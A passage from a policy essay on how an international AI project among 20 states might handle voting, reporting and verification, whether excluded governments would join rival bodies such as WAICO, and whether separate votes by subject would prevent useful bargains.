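The 20 states could therefore begin with reporting, verification and the delay, and promise to negotiate the double majority within a fixed period. Intelsat began in a similar way, with interim rules and a commitment to replace them. But the dangerous model might arrive before the states agree on the double majority.

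### Would outsiders leave?

Governments that have no say may build their own institution. Guey and colleagues call this "competitive regime creation" and interpret WAICO as an example. They contrast WAICO, which has open membership and emphasizes development, with Western-led bodies that choose members by shared values and concentrate on rights and safety. WAICO's 37 members include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as well as China and Russia.

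Most WAICO members never belonged to the Western-led clubs, so admission rules and the unequal spread of AI explain its appeal better than voting rules do. WAICO is therefore not evidence that states leave when they lose a vote. A state can also join both kinds of body. Open membership does not guarantee influence, since SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or mainly spread Chinese-led standards.

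The eight states with only the reporting commitment would still vote on reporting, shared money and the most dangerous training runs, and could speak on everything else. These rights give them reasons to stay, but they may care more about access to computing power. The project could offer them use of its safer models at a low price, as Forethought's plan does for countries that refrain from training very large ones. A state that received neither useful technology nor protection from the project's risks would lose little by leaving.

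### Would separate votes prevent bargains?

In a single assembly where every member votes on everything, a poor country can support stricter inspections in return for computing power. If it has no vote on inspections, it can't make that trade. This loss of bargaining power especially hurts small states with little money or technology to offer.

But when members can trade votes across subjects, they can block agreements that harm nobody. Van den Bossche's *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making* attributes one member's objection to the WTO's investment agreement to "unrelated" grievances. With separate votes, that member could not have interfered with the agreement's contents, although it might still have objected to the use of common staff.

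The 20 states could keep some room for bargains without giving everyone a vote on everything. They would still negotiate the founding treaty, its amendments and the common budget together. The project states could also sign contracts promising computing time to any country that joined verification. Such a contract lasts longer than a favour exchanged for one vote, but a country that has already opened its clusters to inspectors will have less leverage when the contract is up for renewal.
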